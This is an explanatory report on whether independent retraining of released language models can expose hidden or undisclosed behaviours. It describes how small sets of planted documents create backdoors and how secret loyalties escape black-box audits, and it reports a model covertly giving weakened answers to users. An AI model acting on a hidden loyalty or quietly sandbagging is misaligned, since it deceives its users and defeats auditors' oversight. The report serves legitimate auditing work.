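# Independent replication of released AI models as a check for hidden or undisclosed behaviours

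## What is an independent replication, and how could it expose a hidden behaviour?

An independent replication of a language model is a second model, the *replica*, that outsiders train by following the developer's published account of how it made the *original*, the released model whose behaviour is in question. This account, the *recipe*, covers the data, code, settings and training stages. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code. When the original does something that the replica does not, one explanation is that the developer left something out of the recipe.

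Suppose a company wants its assistant to favour one airline. It adds a few thousand examples to the training data, then publishes the data without them. A traveller who notices the favouritism cannot tell where it came from, because the web might be full of praise for that airline. A replica trained on the published data learns from the same web text but not from the extra examples. If it recommends the airline about as often as the original does, the web text is the more likely cause. If it rarely does, that suggests the original's training included something the company did not disclose.

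As early as 2017, *Neural Trojans* described a buyer who finds training too slow and instead buys a trained neural network from a vendor. The vendor could train in "some hidden functionality" that the buyer never asked for. In a replication, somebody does the training that the buyer skipped and monitors what goes into it.

### How developers make a language model, and where a disposition can enter

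A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Developers can instil one at nearly every stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the usual order of the stages. Olmo 3 is a practical example of them, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model with its training data, its code and the weights saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each training stage for the base model.

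In the first stage, pretraining, the developer collects text, filters it, removes duplicates and trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The Olmo 3 team used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this. They then trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, so that it could handle longer text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

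A developer could slip documents into any of these datasets, and it would not take many. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour triggered by a particular input, in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. Someone looking through trillions of tokens would be very unlikely to come across 250 documents by chance.

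Post-training follows, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of prompts and good responses, using the same next-token prediction as before. The obvious way to add a disposition at this stage is to include extra pairs, as in the airline case. But a base model can already have some of an assistant's habits before post-training begins. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately put instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning into the second phase of base training.

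Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, adjusts the model's weights directly from these pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score responses. In both methods, someone decides which response is better. A slight but consistent bias in those decisions could shape the model even if every pair looked reasonable.

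In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a fixed rule that checks the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this variant as replacing the learned scorer with "a deterministic rule-based verifier". The scoring procedure can itself introduce a disposition, so an outsider who reads every published prompt may find no trace of it.

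Developers could also introduce a hidden behaviour in two ways that get less attention. They can change how a finished model behaves without changing its weights, through the standing instructions and filters in the product built around it. They also choose among candidate models. Ettinger and colleagues ran two versions of one phase in parallel, merged models and evaluated the results before settling on final weights, and they repeated the post-training steps with different settings. This is ordinary good practice, but a developer with a dozen candidates could also pick the one whose leanings it liked, and the complete data and code would then contain no sign of that preference.

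### Undisclosed, hidden, deliberate, accidental

An undisclosed behaviour is one that the developer's documents do not mention, even if it is easy to see. A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary use and testing do not reveal, because it needs a trigger or because its effects look like normal output. Two cases from 2026 show why these terms should be kept separate, though people often confuse them.

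In the first case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit also spread to answers given without that personality, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned out to contain many more goblins. The behaviour was not hidden, since anyone could see it, but it was accidental and undisclosed. No document had mentioned it because OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding it.

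*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer sets out its safety findings, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The behaviour was therefore disclosed but still hidden from the person using the model. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. A changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated two days after release, notes that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards, so whether a behaviour counts as disclosed can depend on which version one reads.

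According to the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the system card also said that the means included altering the prompt and using "steering vectors", which shift a model's internal activity while it runs. Neither requires changing the weights, so even a replica built from a perfect account of the training would lack both.

### Secret loyalties

The case that makes people want this kind of check combines the worrying features of those two examples, because the behaviour is deliberate, undisclosed and hidden. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without that loyalty being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls this actor the *principal*,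 which might be a hostile state, an executive at the AI company or some other powerful party.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises how such loyalties vary. The trigger can be anything from a single password to the model's own continuous reading of the situation, and the model's response can range from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. Banerjee and Aarne consider simple triggers already feasible. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for the broadest form, but thought this might change soon.

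Kwon and colleagues concede that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, such as a published instruction to promote the developer's products. They call for technical methods because secret loyalties are designed to escape these checks. Researchers can already train small-scale secret loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), they point out, and these loyalties escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. They also mention a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up what Elon Musk, the head of its developer xAI, had said. xAI described this as unintended. Forethought's wording requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose, so Grok 4 would not count if xAI is right, though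 its users had no way to tell an accident from an instruction.

How well replication works as a check depends on who is hiding the behaviour. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Dave Banerjee defines a secret loyalty as one concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. Replication is a natural check on a developer that secretly alters its own recipe. It works much less well when an intruder has planted text that the developer then used and published in good faith, because the replica would learn the same loyalty from the same text.

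### Four activities that share a name

"Replication" can mean at least four things in discussions of AI models, and they give very different evidence about a hidden behaviour.

The easiest kind of replication is to download the released weights and run the developer's tests again. This shows whether the reported scores are right. But there is no second model to serve as a baseline, and if the tests missed a behaviour the first time, they will usually miss it again.

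Retraining from the recipe is replication in the full sense, repeating every stage from raw text to finished assistant. It requires a fully open model, one whose developer has released the training data and code along with the weights. The outsiders then know the replica's whole history.

A cheaper option is to start from the developer's own base model and repeat only the post-training. The replica and the original then both inherit any disposition already in the base model, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The comparison is still a fairly sharp test of whether the published post-training accounts for the assistant's behaviour. This option is available only if the developer has released the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released one for Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot carry out even this partial replication for that model.

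In re-execution, a checker repeats the original computation step by step to see whether the numbers match, whereas a replicator trains a similar model to see whether it behaves like the original. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains why re-execution is routine for ordinary software and hard for AI. Anyone can compile a program again from its source and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files; a mismatch reveals tampering. In AI training, processors may add numbers in a varying order, which changes how the results are rounded. These tiny discrepancies compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. Engineers have ways to address this, but they need the developer's cooperation. A replicator therefore has to compare how the models behave, because comparing their weights number by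 number is useless.

### The argument for replication

Laid out in steps, the case for retraining as a check runs as follows.

1. The recipe is complete: it includes everything that shaped the original's behaviour.
2. The replica follows the recipe.
3. The recipe fixes behaviour closely enough that two faithful runs would act alike, apart from small differences due to chance.
4. The comparison would reveal the behaviour if only one of the models had it.

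Conclusion: a difference that remains between original and replica points to something unpublished.

The first premise is the developer's claim, and it is the one being tested. Premises 1 to 3 together predict that the two models will behave alike, so if they do not, at least one of the three is false. Outsiders who have good grounds for the second and third can then conclude that the first is false, which is all the argument establishes. The fourth premise determines whether they would notice a difference, and how much reassurance they can take from finding none. "Unpublished" is also a weaker word than "planted". Had OpenAI published a recipe without the Nerdy reward, a replica would have shown far fewer goblins, and the gap would have looked the same whether OpenAI had left the reward out by mistake or on purpose.

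Each of these premises can fail, and the following sections test them in turn. A release may be incomplete even when its developers try hard to publish everything. *OLMo-Detect* records that the paper on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, reports 939,104 prompts in its fine-tuning mix, while the released dataset contains 939,344. Nothing suggests foul play, and the released dataset is the larger of the two. But the discrepancy of 240 is close to the 250 documents that sufficed for a backdoor in the experiment above. The comparison is loose because the two numbers concern different stages of training, but a mismatch this small is easy to ignore and might still matter. The question of completeness hardly arises for the most advanced models, because the public knows little about how developers build them.

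Following the recipe also involves judgement. The Olmo team tried several settings in post-training, and a replicator who repeats that search may choose different ones and produce a slightly different assistant without making a mistake. As for the third premise, different weights do not necessarily produce different behaviour, and only repeated honest runs can show how much behaviour varies by chance.

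The fourth premise looks like the hardest to secure against a capable adversary. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts flaws only when the code looks American and contains a particular company's name. On every other task, a clean replica and the compromised original could write equally good code, so an outsider who never tried that combination would see two matching models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also starts from a case where the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but its method doesn't need the recipe. Researchers fine-tune a publicly available model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on harmless text, then examine where the two still differ. Harmless text almost never contains the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary workings but not the hidden behaviour. A replica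 trained from a recipe with the planted examples removed would lack the behaviour for much the same reason.

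## Do developers publish enough to retrain their models?

The argument for replication assumes that the recipe includes everything that shaped the original model. For most widely used models that assumption is false, because their developers do not publish a recipe that anyone could follow. Islam and Zaman (2026) measured this shortfall in *What Carries Forward?* by scoring 41 model releases on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. The releases came from 17 families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and 27 were open-weight while 14 were fully open. ChatGPT proposed scores based on the technical reports, model cards and code repositories, and both authors then checked every score against those documents.

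The open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 criteria on average, and the fully open ones met 16.07. The best open-weight releases scored 10, below the worst fully open one at 14. A selection of the criteria shows where the groups differ.

| What the developer published about pretraining | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| The stages of training | 27 | 14 |
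| The size of the dataset | 23 | 14 |
| The methods for processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| The ways it acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| The names of its largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Where others can obtain the data ("data replicability") | 0 | 14 |
| Code for training the model | 0 | 14 |
| The computation used in the final run | 0 | 2 |

Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model can learn roughly how much text it was trained on and what each stage was for, but cannot assemble the same text or run the same training program.

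Islam and Zaman acknowledge that the gap between the groups exists partly because the availability of data and code helped decide which group a release belonged to. For a replicator, it matters more that the two perfect scores require so little. To meet the data criterion, a developer must list the public data it used and the data that others can get from third parties, but it need not mention documents it wrote itself. Under the code criterion, the released code "does not need to match the code used internally". The company in the airline example could therefore meet both criteria and still leave out its extra examples. So the 14 fully open releases give outsiders enough to train a similar model, but not necessarily the complete recipe.

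Some criteria instead give developers too little credit. None of the 41 releases got credit for giving a third party direct access to the data, not even Olmo 3, whose data anyone can download. The criterion requires the developer to name an independent organisation that has access.

Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. For Llama 1, Meta named seven data sources and gave the share of each, such as 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1, it gave only broad categories: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and text in other languages. A replicator could try to rebuild the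 first mixture but would have to guess at the second. The lower scores do not prove that developers chose to withhold information. Older models have had more time to accumulate documentation, and a developer lost the point if it kept a procedure unchanged but didn't say so.

### Post-training

The audit gave no credit for information about fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, the stages in which developers do most to shape an assistant's character. Pretraining matters too, and Islam and Zaman cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues (2026) in which changes to pretraining still had effects after identical post-training. But even a complete account of pretraining would not have explained OpenAI's goblins, which came from a reward. Cerebras-GPT, which scored highest in the audit with 18, is a family of base models from 2023 that its developer never tuned for conversation.

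The best evidence on post-training comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the audit's 24 criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The 13 include companies that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven name the abilities they targeted in post-training. Eight list the measures they took at that stage to reduce risks. Only three report how well those measures worked, and none publishes the code and prompts an outsider would need to reproduce such results.

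These criteria mostly concern the developer's goals. A company could meet all of them without releasing any preference pairs or the scoring procedure it used in reinforcement learning, and a replicator needs both. Developers therefore probably disclose less of what is needed to replicate post-training than the counts suggest.

The index also covers what Islam and Zaman studied, with similar results. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of the 34 criteria on data, computation and methods. IBM met all 34 for its Granite 3.3 model and was the only company to release training code. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits and the wish to protect a competitive advantage explain why disclosure is generally low, but not why IBM discloses so much more than companies facing the same pressures.

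The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, the latest edition. Some of that fall reflects changes to the assessment rather than growing secrecy. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 criteria, kept only nine unchanged, made several stricter and added companies that scored badly. Still, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation used in training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Islam and Zaman's comparison is better evidence of a decline because they applied the same criteria to old and new models.

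### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, scored 32 on the index. That is below the average but close to the scores of Meta, Google and OpenAI, so its entry gives a fair idea of how much developers ordinarily disclose. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* covers DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The index's researchers compiled the report from public documents because DeepSeek did not submit its own.

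DeepSeek is fairly open about the order of its training stages. It pretrained a base model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors. It fine-tuned that model on a few thousand worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It used the resulting model to help produce a larger set of examples, went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on prompts of all kinds. It also reports the processor hours for these stages.

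DeepSeek describes its data in much less detail. It says the pretraining text consisted of "plain web pages and e-books", but names no website, dataset or licensed supplier. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. A replicator who collected different pages would get a different amount of that text, and the retrained model might pick up different habits as a result. DeepSeek also says it reviewed its data to limit the effect of statistical biases "on the model's values", but does not explain how. Anyone looking for the origin of a disposition would most want to repeat that step. The company has released code for running R1 but none for training it.

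DeepSeek disclosed even less about how R1 should behave. It wrote that the last round of reinforcement learning was meant to improve "helpfulness and harmlessness". This earned it the index's point for desired response characteristics, but not the one for permitted and prohibited behaviours. The stated aim is compatible with almost any political or commercial leaning. If R1 refused a question that a replica answered, that aim would not show whether DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse.

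### What "open source" requires

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. For an AI system to qualify as open source under this definition, its developer must release the complete code used to train and run it, including the code for filtering the data and the settings used in training (BigDATAwire, 2024). This is considerably stricter than the transparency index, which requires only that the code work.

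It is more lenient about data. The developer has to provide enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but not the data itself. The Open Source Initiative specifies what this information must include:

- a complete description of all the training data, even data the developer cannot share, with its origin and the methods of selecting, labelling and filtering it;
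- a list of all public training data and where to find it;
- a list of all training data available from third parties, including for a fee.

The dispute is over whether developers can publish information about their training data instead of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative argues that open source exists so that people can modify a system, and that a model's training data is not equivalent to a program's source code. People who adapt a trained model don't necessarily start from its data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the new definition but called data sharing contentious. Others object to having a single threshold. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the software company Percona, criticised the "one size fits all" approach and wanted a spectrum instead. Kluwer Copyright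 Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) mentions one such scale, a Linux Foundation framework that grades openness in three tiers.

The Initiative's argument is good for somebody who wants to adapt a model but much weaker for somebody who wants to check one, because two models could be substantially equivalent on every standard test and still recommend different airlines. Private data can also make the replica differ from the original for innocent reasons, which a dishonest developer could use as an excuse. The definition does help the replicator by calling for a description of *all* the data, since a developer that planted examples and claimed to comply would have to make a false statement rather than just leave the examples out.

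Few developers go even that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the "data recipe" that the definition requires. Mozilla prints the Initiative's older ten-point definition of open source software beside this finding, so it is unclear which definition Mozilla applied. The result still agrees with Islam and Zaman's count of zero among 27 open-weight releases.

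### The EU's summary of training data

The European Union's AI Act demands less detail than the Initiative, but it has legal force and applies to closed models too. Article 53 requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers must name their large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily, and describe any licensed, user or synthetic data in general terms. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders, among others, and its level of detail suits them better than someone trying to replicate a model.

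With such a summary, outsiders could choose web data roughly similar to the original. They might also notice that a model seems to have learned from a kind of source its developer did not declare. They could not rebuild the dataset, because the summary does not identify individual documents or include the filtering code. They also would not notice a few hundred planted documents counted under a heading such as "synthetic data".

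A developer can document a model well by the Act's standards and still leave outsiders unable to retrain it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the Act's documentation requirements as a whole. Apertus 70B, a fully open Swiss model, came first with 38 points out of 42. Two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models got 31, only one point behind the smaller Apertus model. On Islam and Zaman's 24 criteria, however, Gemma 2 scored 5 and Apertus 15.

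### What outsiders can attempt

How much of a replication is possible depends on what the developer has released.

| Release | What outsiders have | What they can attempt | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, such as OpenAI's flagship models | The model's answers and a partial written account | Repeat some published tests, or train an imitator on the answers (distillation) | There is no recipe to follow, and the imitator may copy the disposition too |
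| Open-weight without a base model, such as Qwen 3 32B | The final weights and an outline of the training | Repeat tests and examine the weights | They have no starting point for repeating the post-training |
| Open-weight with a base model, such as DeepSeek-R1 | Both sets of weights and an outline of the training | Redo the post-training with substitute data and code | The substitutes may cause differences, and both models share whatever is in the base model |
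| Fully open, such as Olmo 3 | Weights, data and code | Retrain from scratch, or redo only the post-training | The published data and code may not be exactly what the developer used |

Replication is thus most feasible for models whose developers have hidden the least. A company that planned to give its model a secret loyalty would have little reason to publish its data and code, and no law compels it to publish either in full. Replication could therefore just confirm the honesty of developers whom few people suspected. It would still be useful, since one employee of an open project could tamper with a dataset without the others knowing. A developer might also publish everything except 250 documents and trust that no one would pay to retrain the model.

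An omission can itself be evidence that a developer has something to hide, as defenders of the check can argue, but the evidence is weaker the more often honest developers leave out the same thing. If half of them do, an omission can at most double the odds that a particular developer is hiding something, and if nearly all of them do, it hardly changes the odds. None of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit came with training code that met the criterion, so the absence of such code from the next release would be almost no evidence that its developer is hiding something.

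An omission is more informative when it breaks a pattern. If a developer releases every post-training dataset but one, or stops describing a stage it documented for the previous model, outsiders know which part of the training to ask about and which behaviours to test first. At present they often can't tell whether a missing description is a real gap or whether the procedure is unchanged and the developer didn't describe it again. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed, which would take only a sentence for an unchanged dataset.

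## What have community replications of released models found?

Outsiders have been replicating well-known models since at least 2019, mostly because they wanted a model with the same abilities that they could study and use freely. None of the efforts described here was meant to find hidden behaviours, but they are the best evidence of how closely people can reproduce a model by following its developer's published account, and whether they can explain the remaining differences.

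### History: GPT-2, BERT and CLIP

In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student, trained his own copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-weight language model. OpenAI had held back the full-size version over fears of misuse and had not published every detail of its training. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and kept his code as close to the paper as possible, but his copy was far worse. In an addendum to his account of the project, he reported scores obtained with OpenAI's help. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the copy scored 109.47 and the original 8.63, where lower is better. Leahy blamed his training setup and settings, and thought the faults were easy to fix. He admitted that he had let his training and test text mix, which made his own measurements unreliable.

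Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the training of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They varied the training settings and the amount of text, and ended up with a better model. They concluded that Google had stopped training BERT too early.

CLIP is a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images to captions. OpenAI released its weights but not the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train it, so volunteers collected public pairs from the web and trained models of the same design on those. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti et al., 2022) found that as the models grew, OpenAI's improved faster at classifying images, while the open ones improved faster at retrieving them. A poorly made copy would probably have been worse at both. Since the designs were identical and the training methods similar, the researchers attributed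 the difference to the data. A check for undisclosed behaviour would need the same kind of inference, but the researchers could not confirm theirs because OpenAI's data was unreleased.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 on checkable answers

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, prompted many more replication attempts than any of these. Most replicators focused on one stage of its training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek had first applied this to a base model, without any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero.

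The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer scores 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. To keep each update small, a limit called the clip stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. The program never scores the reasoning, but habits such as double-checking become more common because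 answers that contain them are right more often.

DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for putting its answer in the required format and for keeping to the language of the question. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), DeepSeek said that the language reward slightly lowered performance but that people preferred the result. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the replications, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) list the rewards that each project used. The replicators rewarded correctness, format and length, but left out the language reward, which DeepSeek had published and which shaped behaviour without raising scores.

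Replicators could not copy some other parts of the training because DeepSeek withheld its training problems, its settings for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the weighting of its different rewards.

### Thirty points instead of 47

DeepSeek had also tried the R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open-weight base model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024, an American competition exam with 30 problems. Outsiders could start from the same base model and try to match that score.

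In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results. Their first run used plain GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used, and scored only 30% on the AIME 2024 maths benchmark, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out "critical training details". They then made four changes to the training method, which raised their score to 50%.

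The clip kept unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 in one update. An unusual reasoning step therefore has little chance of becoming common even when it works, and the model's answers soon become nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%.

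Many problems also gave the model nothing to learn from, because every advantage is zero when all 16 answers to a problem are right or all are wrong. The number of such problems grew as the model improved. The team discarded them and drew new ones until each batch contained only problems with mixed results.

Third, Yu and colleagues gave every token equal weight. GRPO gives every answer the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. This made the model slow to learn from good long answers and to unlearn the gibberish in bad ones.

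Finally, the training program cut off answers that ran too long and scored them as failures, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first excluded these answers from the updates. Later they added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the cut-off at 20,480.

| Training method, each line adding to the one above | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
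| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Discard problems with uniform results | 50 |

The final run beat DeepSeek's score in half the training steps. This doesn't show that DeepSeek used these four techniques without disclosing them, because the team also used its own set of 17,000 problems, many rewritten to have whole-number answers, and removed a GRPO penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The table also shows the changes in only one order, so the last change might have added more or fewer than eight points if it had come first.

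A second team soon matched DeepSeek's model using a different training algorithm. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same base model but replaced GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. The team used about 129,000 problems and rewarded only correct answers. Their model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's. It scored 92.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 91.6% for DeepSeek's model, and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, compared with 55.0%.

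On an exam of 30 problems, the gap between 47% and 50% is less than one problem. Two rather different recipes therefore gave almost the same result as DeepSeek's, so the score doesn't show which of them DeepSeek's resembled or rule out an extra ingredient unrelated to mathematics. The plain run's shortfall is also weak evidence of concealment. Yu and colleagues may well be right that DeepSeek omitted something important, but as far as anyone can tell, it was ordinary engineering detail.

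Replicators also had little besides scores to compare. Interconnects lists R1, R1-Zero and some smaller models trained on R1's answers as released, but not DeepSeek's 32B run. Hu and colleagues copied that run's results from DeepSeek's paper and left AIME 2025 blank because the paper gave no figure for it.

### Open-R1 and the wider set

Zhang and colleagues' survey covers several more projects that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B. These projects scored between 48.1 and 60.4 on AIME 2024, all above DeepSeek's 47. R1 itself scored 79.8, but it started from DeepSeek's own, much larger base model, which none of the replications in the survey used. They therefore replicated R1's method on smaller models rather than R1 in the strict sense.

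Other projects tried to reproduce the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 using 800,000 examples, none of which it released. Open-R1, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, took about 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. It checked most of the solutions with a program and had another language model judge 12% of them. Its model with about seven billion weights scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 and 90.6% on MATH-500. DeepSeek's model of the same size scored 55.5% and 92.8%.

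The data probably explains part of that gap, but the starting models also differed. Open-R1 began with a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek began with a base model. The AM project trained base models on 1.4 million examples and matched DeepSeek's 32B distilled model almost exactly, scoring 72.7% to DeepSeek's 72.6%. Light-R1 started from an instruction-trained model and scored 73.0% with roughly 79,000 mathematics examples, so more data evidently isn't the only way to close the gap.

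As checks for undisclosed behaviour, these projects have two weaknesses that their scores don't reveal. First, their training examples came from R1, so a disposition in R1 could have passed into the copies. Second, nearly all of them left out the part of DeepSeek's data most likely to shape a disposition. About 200,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples covered non-reasoning tasks such as writing and role-play. Of the eight other projects the survey compares, only AM included any such examples.

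*Ring-Zero* (2026) has since scaled up R1-Zero-style training to a trillion weights, but it presents a new model rather than a replication of an existing one. No outside replication of a model first released in 2026 seems to have appeared yet.

### Qwen improves on random rewards

Nearly all of these replicators built on Qwen, which made it hard to tell what the training method contributed and what was already in the model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had begun testing the method on a range of open base models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the rewards as well as the models. It used the same GRPO recipe on ten models: four from Qwen, four from Meta's Llama family and two versions of OLMo 2. Some runs rewarded correct answers, while others rewarded answers that had the right format, answers that matched a label known to be wrong, or answers chosen at random.

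Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, improved whatever the reward. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues used the same training recipe for every model, so the cause had to lie in the models they started from.

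The team found one difference in how Qwen solves problems. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it were right much less often. The share of answers with code rose to 95.6% after training on random rewards. The team got much of the benefit without training. When they forced each answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, the model's score rose by 15 points, while that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell by more than 20.

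Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of the clip. On average, these rewards push each token's probability up as often as down. But once the probability has fallen past the lower limit, the clip blocks further downward pushes but not upward ones. Once it has risen past the upper limit, the clip blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, because 120% of 0.85 is more than 1, so the clip can only correct it upward. The model therefore becomes even more likely to write what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched the clip off, training no longer produced the same steady gains, and results rose or fell by chance across repeated runs.

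The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open. The version presented at ICML 2026 gives the clip as the explanation and recommends random-reward runs as a routine control.

### Test questions in Qwen's training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen's training data had included questions from the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any question from LiveMathBench, a set of problems published in 2025 after Qwen's release.

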